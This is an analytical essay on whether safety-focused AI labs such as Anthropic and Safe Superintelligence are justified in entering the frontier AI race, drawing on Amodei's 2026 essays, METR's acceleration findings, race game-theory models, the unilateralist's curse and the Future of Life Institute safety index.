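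Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. In a memo to OpenAI's board, which he discussed under oath in Musk's lawsuit, he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that his conduct didn't require his removal. Although Sutskever distrusted OpenAI's leadership, the new company's founding statement named no rival and didn't argue that somebody worse would otherwise lead. Its founders wrote that a single product and a suitable business model would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would avoid getting stuck in a "competitive rat race".

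Safe Superintelligence therefore fits the pattern of distrust better than it fits the good-actor rationale. Musk and Altman objected to particular competitors, whereas Safe Superintelligence's founders objected to how competition affects a lab's judgement. Their objection would apply equally to a careful lab that sells products, such as Anthropic.

The sequence from Google to OpenAI, and from OpenAI to Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, shows that the argument has no natural stopping point, because anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use it to justify one more company. OpenAI began as the careful alternative to Google, and within eight years two sets of former insiders were offering careful alternatives to OpenAI. The sequence is sometimes presented as proof that the argument is only an excuse, but it doesn't quite prove that, since each group might have been right about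 the lab it left or opposed.

### From staying near the frontier to leading it

In its early statements, Anthropic said it wanted to be close to the frontier without pushing it forward. On a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models much bigger than other organisations' models, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

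Anthropic wrote something similar in its "Core views" a year later, saying it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic had given up the chance to start the chatbot boom itself. That was a large sacrifice and good evidence that the company meant what it said at the time.

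Both statements describe a policy and a preference, not a promise never to lead, and people who accuse Anthropic of breaking a public commitment tend to overstate how firm the wording was. But a reader in early 2023 could reasonably have expected the company to keep avoiding the lead.

Within weeks, Anthropic was telling investors something different. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. The document said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. A company that believes this can't be content with second place, since it would soon become permanent. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can regret a race and still expect it to have a winner, but they give very different impressions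 of what Anthropic was trying to do.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. By 2026 it described itself as the leader. Amodei wrote in October that the company had finished its first Mythos-class models in February but held back their general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, quoted his estimate that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Amodei offered this as evidence of restraint, and it is some evidence. But Anthropic was already setting the pace when it delayed these models, whereas in 2022 it had held back a model to avoid doing so.

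Amodei wrote in October that the race to the top had "always" been Anthropic's strategy, and in November that the theory behind the company was the same as ever. The underlying idea may not have changed, but Anthropic now emphasizes a different reason for competing. In 2023 it stressed that safety researchers need access to large models, for which being close behind is good enough. By 2026 the emphasis was on influence over other companies, which increases with the size of the lead. In the October post, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says he has repeatedly learned that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" at the frontier.

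If he learned it from experience, he changed his position because he had new evidence. Alternatively, commercial success may have put Anthropic in the lead, and the reasoning may then have changed to fit. The documents can't show which happened, because a company would publish much the same statements in both cases. Circumstances may also have changed. Holding Claude back in 2022 might have helped prevent a race, but after ChatGPT the race had started, and further delay would have done much less good.

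### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei published three long essays on policy between June and November 2026, and the argument for competing appears differently in each.

In June, Amodei (2026) focused on government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describing a dilemma for developers who wanted to handle AI responsibly. They expected AI to change society as thoroughly as the industrial revolution, but judged only by what it could do at the time, it resembled the latest consumer app. Few policymakers or companies would accept strict rules for something so mundane. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take either, so an early law might have missed them. Anthropic had therefore backed measures that kept options open, such as export controls on chips and laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests.

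By June, Amodei thought the dangers were plain enough to justify binding rules. He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory testing and audits and a regulator that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He was also encouraged that other companies had come to accept positions Anthropic had held for years. His proposal was a significant addition to the good-actor rationale, because such a regulator would be unnecessary if a responsible company's example were enough to improve the whole industry. Amodei can reply that example and law work together, since a practice is easier to require once a successful company has shown it is affordable.

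In his September essay, Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that hurrying would be reckless. Anthropic had sought "a middle way" by showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and by making safety something companies compete on. He then argued that this was no longer enough and that the whole industry should slow down.

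In that sentence, unlike in 2015, the feared winner is an authoritarian state instead of an American company. This makes the first premise easier to defend, since American law can't stop Chinese research, but it is a weaker reason for founding Anthropic. Anthropic's most obvious competitors in 2021 were OpenAI and Google, and without Anthropic, those two would still have been there to keep authoritarian states from taking the lead.

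Commercial success has also become part of the case. Once a company sets out to prove that being careful is profitable, every large contract counts as evidence. This reasoning is coherent and probably right about how industries work, because rivals are unlikely to copy a bankrupt firm. But since the same sale can serve both the mission and the business, outsiders can no longer easily tell which of the two motivated a decision.

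### The race to the top

The fullest account of the race to the top is in November's essay. Amodei began by asking whether to work on AI at all, a question that had troubled him before Anthropic existed. He thought the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he disagreed with people who pictured AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If several companies can build powerful AI, one company's choices can lower the risk from its own models. The race to the top is meant to explain how those choices could also lower the risk from other companies' models.

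He described three mechanisms. First, once a company publishes a technique for making models safer, others can adopt it. Second, responsible practices attract the best researchers and push other companies to match those practices. Third, detailed public analyses of the risks should help society oversee the industry.

Amodei illustrated the second mechanism with an example from recruiting. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He wrote that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people pursuing their own interests produce a result none of them planned.

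Suppose a rival loses ten sought-after researchers in a year because it doesn't publish its safety tests. Publishing them might take a few weeks of work, so the rival would do better to publish than to keep losing people. But if the practice were to delay each new model by six months, keeping the ten researchers would probably not be worth the delay. The mechanism should therefore spread easy and visible practices more readily than burdensome or hidden ones. So far, the only evidence here on whether it has done so is Amodei's own recollection.

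Some of these mechanisms don't require a company to have a leading model. A university can publish a safety technique, for example. A leading model helps a company recruit talented people but doesn't guarantee that they will want to join. An outside evaluator with enough access could also analyse the risks of the newest models.

Amodei also said that the race to the top does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than ...". He had made a similar point on Fridman's podcast two years earlier, where he said it was about arranging things so that every company could be a good guy, not about being the good guy. On this account, Anthropic doesn't need to beat its rivals, because it aims to change how they behave.

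This argument differs from the one in Altman's email. If the goal is for someone other than Google to get there first, only the order of arrival counts, whereas a lab that wants to raise everyone's standards can succeed while finishing third. But Amodei also uses the older argument. Later in the same essay, he gave as one reason against a pause that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argues from influence when discussing American companies and from order of arrival when discussing authoritarian states, as Altman did about Google. The recruiting mechanism would have little effect on a state laboratory anyway, since few people choose between a job there and one at Anthropic. The company's constitution, published the same year, still states the good-actor rationale plainly.

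Some critics reject Amodei's denial about the race to the top. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), infers from the company's conduct a plan very close to the one he disavows. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI that it thinks it can control. It will then pause and use up its lead on safety research, and finally let AI rapidly improve itself so that it can attempt a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that removes the danger posed by everybody else.

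CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic may have a lead of less than a month, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The reading is an inference about Anthropic's intentions, and a company that wanted only influence would also train the best models it could. The two accounts predict different behavior mainly if Anthropic gains a decisive lead, which it hasn't yet had.

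Amodei's most important concession concerns the fourth premise, that the good a developer does exceeds the harm from speeding up the race. He acknowledged "a real tension": a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He gave no estimate of either effect. He wrote that Anthropic had spent six years trying to manage this tension, imperfectly and with many mistakes, and that its record nevertheless validated the strategy. In 2023 the company had said that its research might hasten dangerous technology, and Amodei was now saying that its position in the market does so.

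### Safety from "second place"

The sharpest version of the case for leading dates from the autumn of 2026 and is also the hardest to trace. On 29 September the White House published an AI safety accord signed by six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord recommends internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, outside auditors and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and several of the companies' existing practices already met parts of it. Amodei signed for Anthropic. Musk and Brockman, who had argued over OpenAI's structure nine years earlier, also signed.

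Some weeks later Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to him at odds with its talk of caution. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduced, included deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In the eighth item, Calvin said Anthropic had commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The quotation is second-hand, and Calvin attributed it to the company without naming a speaker or giving the surrounding sentences. Amodei signed the accord, but that isn't enough to attribute the words to him.

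But Amodei didn't disown them. In Mowshowitz's summary of his reply, he agreed that the last three items on the list, including this one, could have been handled better, and took responsibility. He defended the spending on computing and research as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He also said that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised followed from the company's basic strategy.

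The remark claims much more than Amodei does when he writes at length:

| Statement | What it implies for a lab in second place |
|---|---|
| Remark in Calvin's list, after 29 September | It can't do safety at all |
| Amodei's post, 21 October | Its influence is much weaker if it falls away from the frontier |
| Amodei's essay, November | Its influence is weaker, but it still has some |

The middle statement can include a close second, since a lab can be at the frontier without being first, as Anthropic was for years. Constantin paraphrased it as saying that the strategy "only works" at the frontier, which is stronger than what Amodei wrote. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei wrote that people often wrongly assume the race to the top works only for the leading company.

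Taken literally, the remark is false, because Anthropic did some of its best-known safety research while OpenAI had the stronger models. The remark may have been a slip, or shorthand for the milder claim that the leader has more influence over standards. The difference matters because a lab that believed the literal version would have to stay ahead of even a careful rival, whereas OpenAI's Charter committed it to letting such a rival pass.

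## Would it be built anyway, and does another competitor speed it up?

The claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually is much weaker than the claim that someone would build it just as soon if the company stayed out. A company that joins the race can be right that advanced AI would have come eventually and still do harm by bringing it forward, and being right about that doesn't excuse the harm.

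If rivals would have built the same system on the same day, a newcomer doesn't make AI arrive any sooner. But if AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2032 because of the newcomer, people lose two years in which they could have done safety research, passed laws or negotiated treaties. As a made-up example, suppose each month of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. A company that brings AI forward by ten months then raises that chance by five points, even if AI was certain to arrive eventually. The extra time matters less if nobody uses it well, or if OpenAI was right that an early start is safer.

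It is also easier to claim that advanced AI would be built anyway if one company stopped than if all of them did. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But OpenAI and Google can each make the same argument about their competitors, and it is true for each company partly because the others act on it. Critics sometimes guess that if all three stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later. Nobody has good evidence for a figure like that, but some delay seems very likely.

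People who call AI inevitable often have China in mind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argued that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, China may still build superintelligence eventually, but when it does so depends partly on how hard American companies push.

### What METR found at Anthropic

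The closest outside look at a safety-branded lab's speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

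On the main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. People still direct the most important parts of the work.

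Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster the researchers must be working for the pace of progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose methods used to supply 60% of it, an invented share that fits Cotra's estimates. To double the total while computing power grows as before, methods have to improve (2 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to do 2.7² ≈ 7 times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra put the speed-up needed by now at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

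Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone who weighed the harm from acceleration a year earlier probably used too low a figure.

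ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the group's finding alongside Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. The finding shows that his appeals had not yet slowed his own company, but not that he was insincere.

### Would rivals have advanced regardless?

METR compared Anthropic with the company's own past. That comparison doesn't measure how much sooner AI will arrive because Anthropic exists, which depends on what the other labs would have done without it.

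Defenders reply that rivals would have advanced anyway. Mowshowitz wrote that the finding is consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, which suggests that Anthropic isn't the only lab speeding up. If every leading lab has doubled its pace, removing Anthropic would delay the frontier by little more than its lead, plus any delay from the others facing less pressure. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, each year it pulls ahead of its rivals by what used to be a year's progress, and the defenders' reply fails.

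The public data can't settle this. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which could suggest that the rest of the field is accelerating less. But METR said the estimate could also be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes it as wanting to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing that information would hardly accelerate rivals who were about to discover it anyway, so Anthropic evidently thinks it would save them time. Withholding it limits how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors, but the reason it gives is hard to reconcile with the claim that they would have got there just as soon without it. Anthropic may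 also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

Rivals can learn from a leading model even if its maker publishes nothing, by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that current security can't stop a well-resourced government from stealing a model. They also cite an argument that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A careful lab that advances the frontier may therefore help careless labs reach the same capabilities sooner.

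Clearer examples of safety-minded people hastening AI include the work of Anthropic's founders on GPT-3 and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI also released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Other labs had been experimenting with the same idea, but many critics think they put large sums into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Somebody else would presumably have done each of these things. The delay might be only a month for a discovery that everyone is pursuing, but it could be years for an unpopular idea that only a handful of people are working on.

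### One more team in the race

A new competitor can do harm without changing when AI is built, if it makes the others cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

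Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. In return it accepts an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

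The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise this chance. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, and therefore bears less of the risk it adds by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

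| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capability raises the danger because it lets teams see when a gamble would help them. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it cuts precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions of Δ/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the next team. If *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it takes precautions of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. A new team that enters only 0.2 behind the leader doesn't win, but the leader cuts its precautions to 0.2 in response, which doubles the chance of disaster to 80%.

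There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. When enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a large advantage, it can also be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

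All the teams in this model care equally about safety, so none of them can be the good actor, and the model can't refute the good-actor rationale. It does show an added risk that a newcomer's better precautions would have to outweigh. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams build trust or merge, which is roughly what OpenAI's Charter once promised in its clause about stepping aside. The good-actor rationale tends to have the opposite effect, because a lab that tells its staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe is raising *e*, the enmity between teams.

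### Benevolent preemption

A newer model lets a lab believe that it is safer than its rival. In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players decide whether to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. This has probability π. If the system is misaligned, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the average payoffs are:

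- Going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Following: −(1 − π)*D*

The advantage of going first is the difference between them, π*V* − *I*. The size of the catastrophe, *D*, doesn't affect the decision, because a player who expects the rival to deploy anyway faces the same catastrophe either way.

Suppose the prize is worth 30, π is 80%, *I* is 8 and *D* is 200. Going first yields 24 − 40 − 8 = −24 on average, and following yields −40. Both players therefore rush to deploy a system that each expects to do them more harm than good. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10, above which going first beats following, to 60, above which going first yields a gain on average. Doubling *D* to 400 raises the upper limit to 110 but leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either player.

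Tan then supposes that a player thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. This adds a term to the advantage of going first:

*D*(π_self − π_rival)

If a lab thinks it has an 85% chance of aligning its AI and its rival has a 70% chance, the extra term is 200 × 0.15 = 30, as much as the whole prize in the example. That is more than the cost of 8, so the lab would want to deploy first even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls the term a "saviour premium" and the behaviour "benevolent preemption". The premium grows with *D*, so people who fear a catastrophe more have a stronger reason to hurry.

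Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who reason like this. The description fits Musk and Amodei better than Altman, because the argument Tan attributes to Altman is mostly about keeping AGI out of authoritarian hands.

The premium isn't a mistake if the lab really is safer, because going first spares everyone a riskier system. But if two labs each give themselves 85% and the other 70%, at least one is wrong, and both will still feel the full premium. Tan links this to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors is the one who goes ahead.

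The cancellation depends on the rival deploying just as soon whatever the first player does. If holding back for a year made the rival hold back too, or gave regulators time to act, a player who waited would face a smaller chance of catastrophe, and *D* would matter again. Tan acknowledges related work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that before a race begins, a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Tan's own remedies change the payoffs of a race already under way. One is to make whoever deploys first liable for the damage, a cost that wouldn't cancel because it would fall on the leader alone. The other is to share the prize with the loser.

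### Whether racing is worth it

Most published arguments for racing are about countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they first set out the case for it thoroughly. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain enough power to dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

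Rendall and colleagues add three supporting arguments. Aligned AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so waiting would delay these benefits. A lead could also grow very quickly once AI does the research, and METR's findings make this more plausible than it was when Rendall and colleagues wrote. The third argument, which matters most to a safety-branded lab, is that a slower AI industry might also mean slower safety research if that research depends on advanced models, as Anthropic argued in 2023. If so, bringing AI forward by a few months reduces safety less than it seems to. The paper also cites Sarah Kreps's 2025 RAND essay on how faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable.

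Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the point about safety research by arguing that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn when a model is too dangerous to build or release, and those tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. A supporter of racing could reply that AI now does a large share of the research, so safety work can speed up as well. Whether it does depends on how much AI labour and computing the labs give it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

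Technical research also doesn't address some dangers. Someone could use a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power, or a country that is losing the race could start a war to avoid being dominated. Preventing these takes laws and treaties, and legislatures don't work faster just because AI develops faster. Winning may also bring less of an advantage than the competitors think, because a rival that is only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

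Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice of whether to race with payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They think supporters of racing would give each side 2 if both race, but they lower this to 1 because of the dangers. Racing is still better whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Their case against racing therefore also requires that racing make the other side more likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *q* if you race and *r* if you don't. Racing then gives you 4 − 3*q* on average and holding back gives you 3 − 3*r*, so holding back is better when *q* − *r* is more than a third. The exact fraction means little, because they intended only the order of the payoffs to matter.

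A government might well influence a rival that much through treaties or threats, especially if China isn't yet racing. One company among several has fewer ways to do so, which weakens the case against a lab racing. But relying on this point is awkward for Anthropic, because its "race to the top" assumes that a single company's example can change what its competitors do.

### A break-even rule for entry

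A company deciding whether to enter has to weigh its extra care against the acceleration it causes. The numbers below are illustrative, and probably no one could know the real ones.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful lab wins and 30% if a rival wins. If the careful lab stays out, a rival wins and the risk is 30%. If it enters, it wins with probability 0.4, but its entry adds *a* percentage points of risk whoever wins, because AI arrives sooner or because everyone cuts corners. The risk in percent is then:

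0.4 × (15 + *a*) + 0.6 × (30 + *a*) = 24 + *a*

Entry helps only if 24 + *a* is less than 30, so *a* must be less than 6, which is 0.4 × (30 − 15). The lab's extra care lowers the risk only when it wins, but acceleration adds risk whoever wins.

Now suppose the lab's confidence in its own responsibility leads it to take chances it would otherwise have refused, raising the risk if it wins from 15% to 20%, before acceleration. The total becomes 26 + *a*, and the limit falls to 0.4 × (30 − 20) = 4.

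| | Lab stays out | Lab enters, *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No added risk from self-confidence | 30% | 29% |
| Self-confidence adds 5 points | 30% | 31% |

With *a* = 5, entry changes from acceptable to harmful, although the lab's speed and its rivals are the same in both rows. In general, if the lab wins with probability *p*, the rival's risk is *R*, the lab's own risk is *C* and self-confidence adds *b*, entry helps only if:

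*a* < *p*(*R* − *C* − *b*)

Any effect of moral licensing would be part of *b*, as would any other bias with the same effect. The experiments don't give a value for *b*. The larger replications found little or no licensing on average, and nobody knows how to convert a shift in students' answers about a cement company into percentage points of catastrophe risk. Because *p* multiplies *b*, overconfidence lowers the limit more for a lab that is likely to win. At *p* = 0.8, the limit falls from 12 points to 8. A self-confident lab may also hurry more, which would raise *a*.

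*R* has to be the risk from whichever developer the newcomer displaces. If the lab's 40% chance of winning is taken entirely from another fairly careful lab, with a risk of 20%, the limit is only 0.4 × (20 − 15) = 2 points, and it would fall to zero if the lab had underestimated its own risk by 5 points. The first careful lab to enter a field of careless ones therefore has a much better case for entering than the fourth careful lab does.

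If each month that AI is brought forward adds half a point of risk, the 6-point limit is reached at twelve months and the 4-point limit at eight. If Anthropic's rivals would have stayed at the old pace without it, the extra year of progress implied by METR's estimate would reach the twelve-month limit in a single year. If they would have made all but three months of that progress anyway, *a* would be only 1.5, and entry would pass even with the overconfidence.

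## Is the safety-branded developer safer, and who decides?

Whether entry passes the break-even rule depends heavily on how much safer the new lab is than the rival it displaces. If its founders believe the gap is 15 points but it is zero, they will speed up the race without making it safer. The founders are usually the first to estimate that gap, and they have a stake in the answer.

### Thinking oneself better than average

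Tappin and McKay (2017), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked 270 people how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person. The traits concerned morality, sociability and agency, which roughly means competence and drive. Rating yourself above average can be rational. A woman who knows that she returned a lost wallet last week, but knows nothing about a stranger, has some reason to rate the stranger closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore tried to separate the rational part of the difference between each person's two ratings from the irrational part. Virtually everyone irrationally inflated their own moral qualities, and did so more than for the other traits. This inflation wasn't linked to self-esteem, so people don't seem to do it simply because they like themselves.

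If almost every lab would call itself the safest, outsiders learn very little from hearing one say it. Suppose one of four labs is the safest and an outsider doesn't know which. The safest lab would make the claim 95% of the time, and each of the others 90% of the time. When a lab makes the claim, the chance that it is true rises from 25% to 26%.

The study doesn't fully apply to companies, because its participants compared themselves with an abstract average person, whereas a lab compares itself with named rivals whose records it can look up. *Personal Contact, Individuation, and the Better-Than-Average Effect* (Alicke, Klotz and colleagues, 1995) found that students felt less superior to a particular person sitting near them than to the average student. But founders who left a lab because they distrusted its leaders are hardly neutral when they compare it with their own. Character is also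 only part of what makes a lab safe, since honest people can run a sloppy test, and character probably matters less as a company grows. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

And of course some people really are more honest than average. The illusion is a reason to look for evidence from somebody else.

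### When the most optimistic actor decides

A group can go wrong even if none of its members is vain. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several well-intentioned people can each take some step alone, and each has to guess whether it would do good. The step happens if even one of them overestimates the good it would do.

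Suppose five groups each consider founding a frontier lab, and a new lab would make the world worse by 10 units. Their honest estimates of its value are −22, −14, −11, −6 and +3. The average is correct, but the fifth group founds the lab because its own estimate is positive. The chance of this mistake grows with the number of groups. If each estimate is the true value plus an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 10, a single group wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* groups does so is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is about 58% for five groups and 82% for ten.

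Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their estimates or defer to the group. Each could also set a higher bar for acting, because its decision matters most when everyone else has declined. In the example, if each group acted only on an estimate above about +8, the chance that any of them mistakenly founded a lab would fall back to 16%. If a new lab were really worth +10, at least one of the five groups would still found it more than 98% of the time.

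The unilateralist's curse fits the decision to found a lab fairly well, because a founder can go ahead even if everyone else declines. Someone who sees that many informed people considered founding a lab and decided against it has evidence that she is overestimating its value. But the model assumes that people's errors are at least partly independent. Researchers at the leading labs read the same papers and have often worked together, so they may all be wrong in the same direction, in which case pooling their estimates wouldn't help much. The model also treats founding a lab as something that happens once, whereas a fifth lab in a crowded field adds only part of the harm and perhaps only part of the good.

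If a slowdown works only when every lab holds back, the lab least worried about the danger determines how fast they all move. This may be the more important application today because the labs already exist.

### Grades from outside

The best-known outside comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Scores from the summer 2025 edition allow a rough comparison over a year.

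| | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F | D |
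| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

Anthropic came first overall, which gives some outside support to the claim that it is safer than its rivals. That support is much stronger for the comparison with xAI or Mistral than for the one with OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as people. This is the domain closest to Anthropic's stated reason for existing. Anthropic did better than OpenAI in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C.

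The institute acknowledges that its experts relied mostly on public documents, couldn't check what companies told them, and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. Safety culture and the security of model files are hard to observe from outside, so the grades may not reflect much of what matters. The method also favours companies that publish a lot, so a careful lab that published little would score badly. Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, isn't on the list.

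The people behind the grades are probably biased against Anthropic rather than for it. In November the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which promoted a statement signed by David Krueger, one of the seven graders. This criticism makes it more believable that Anthropic deserved to rank first. But the low grades for every company may partly reflect how dangerous the graders consider the whole enterprise.

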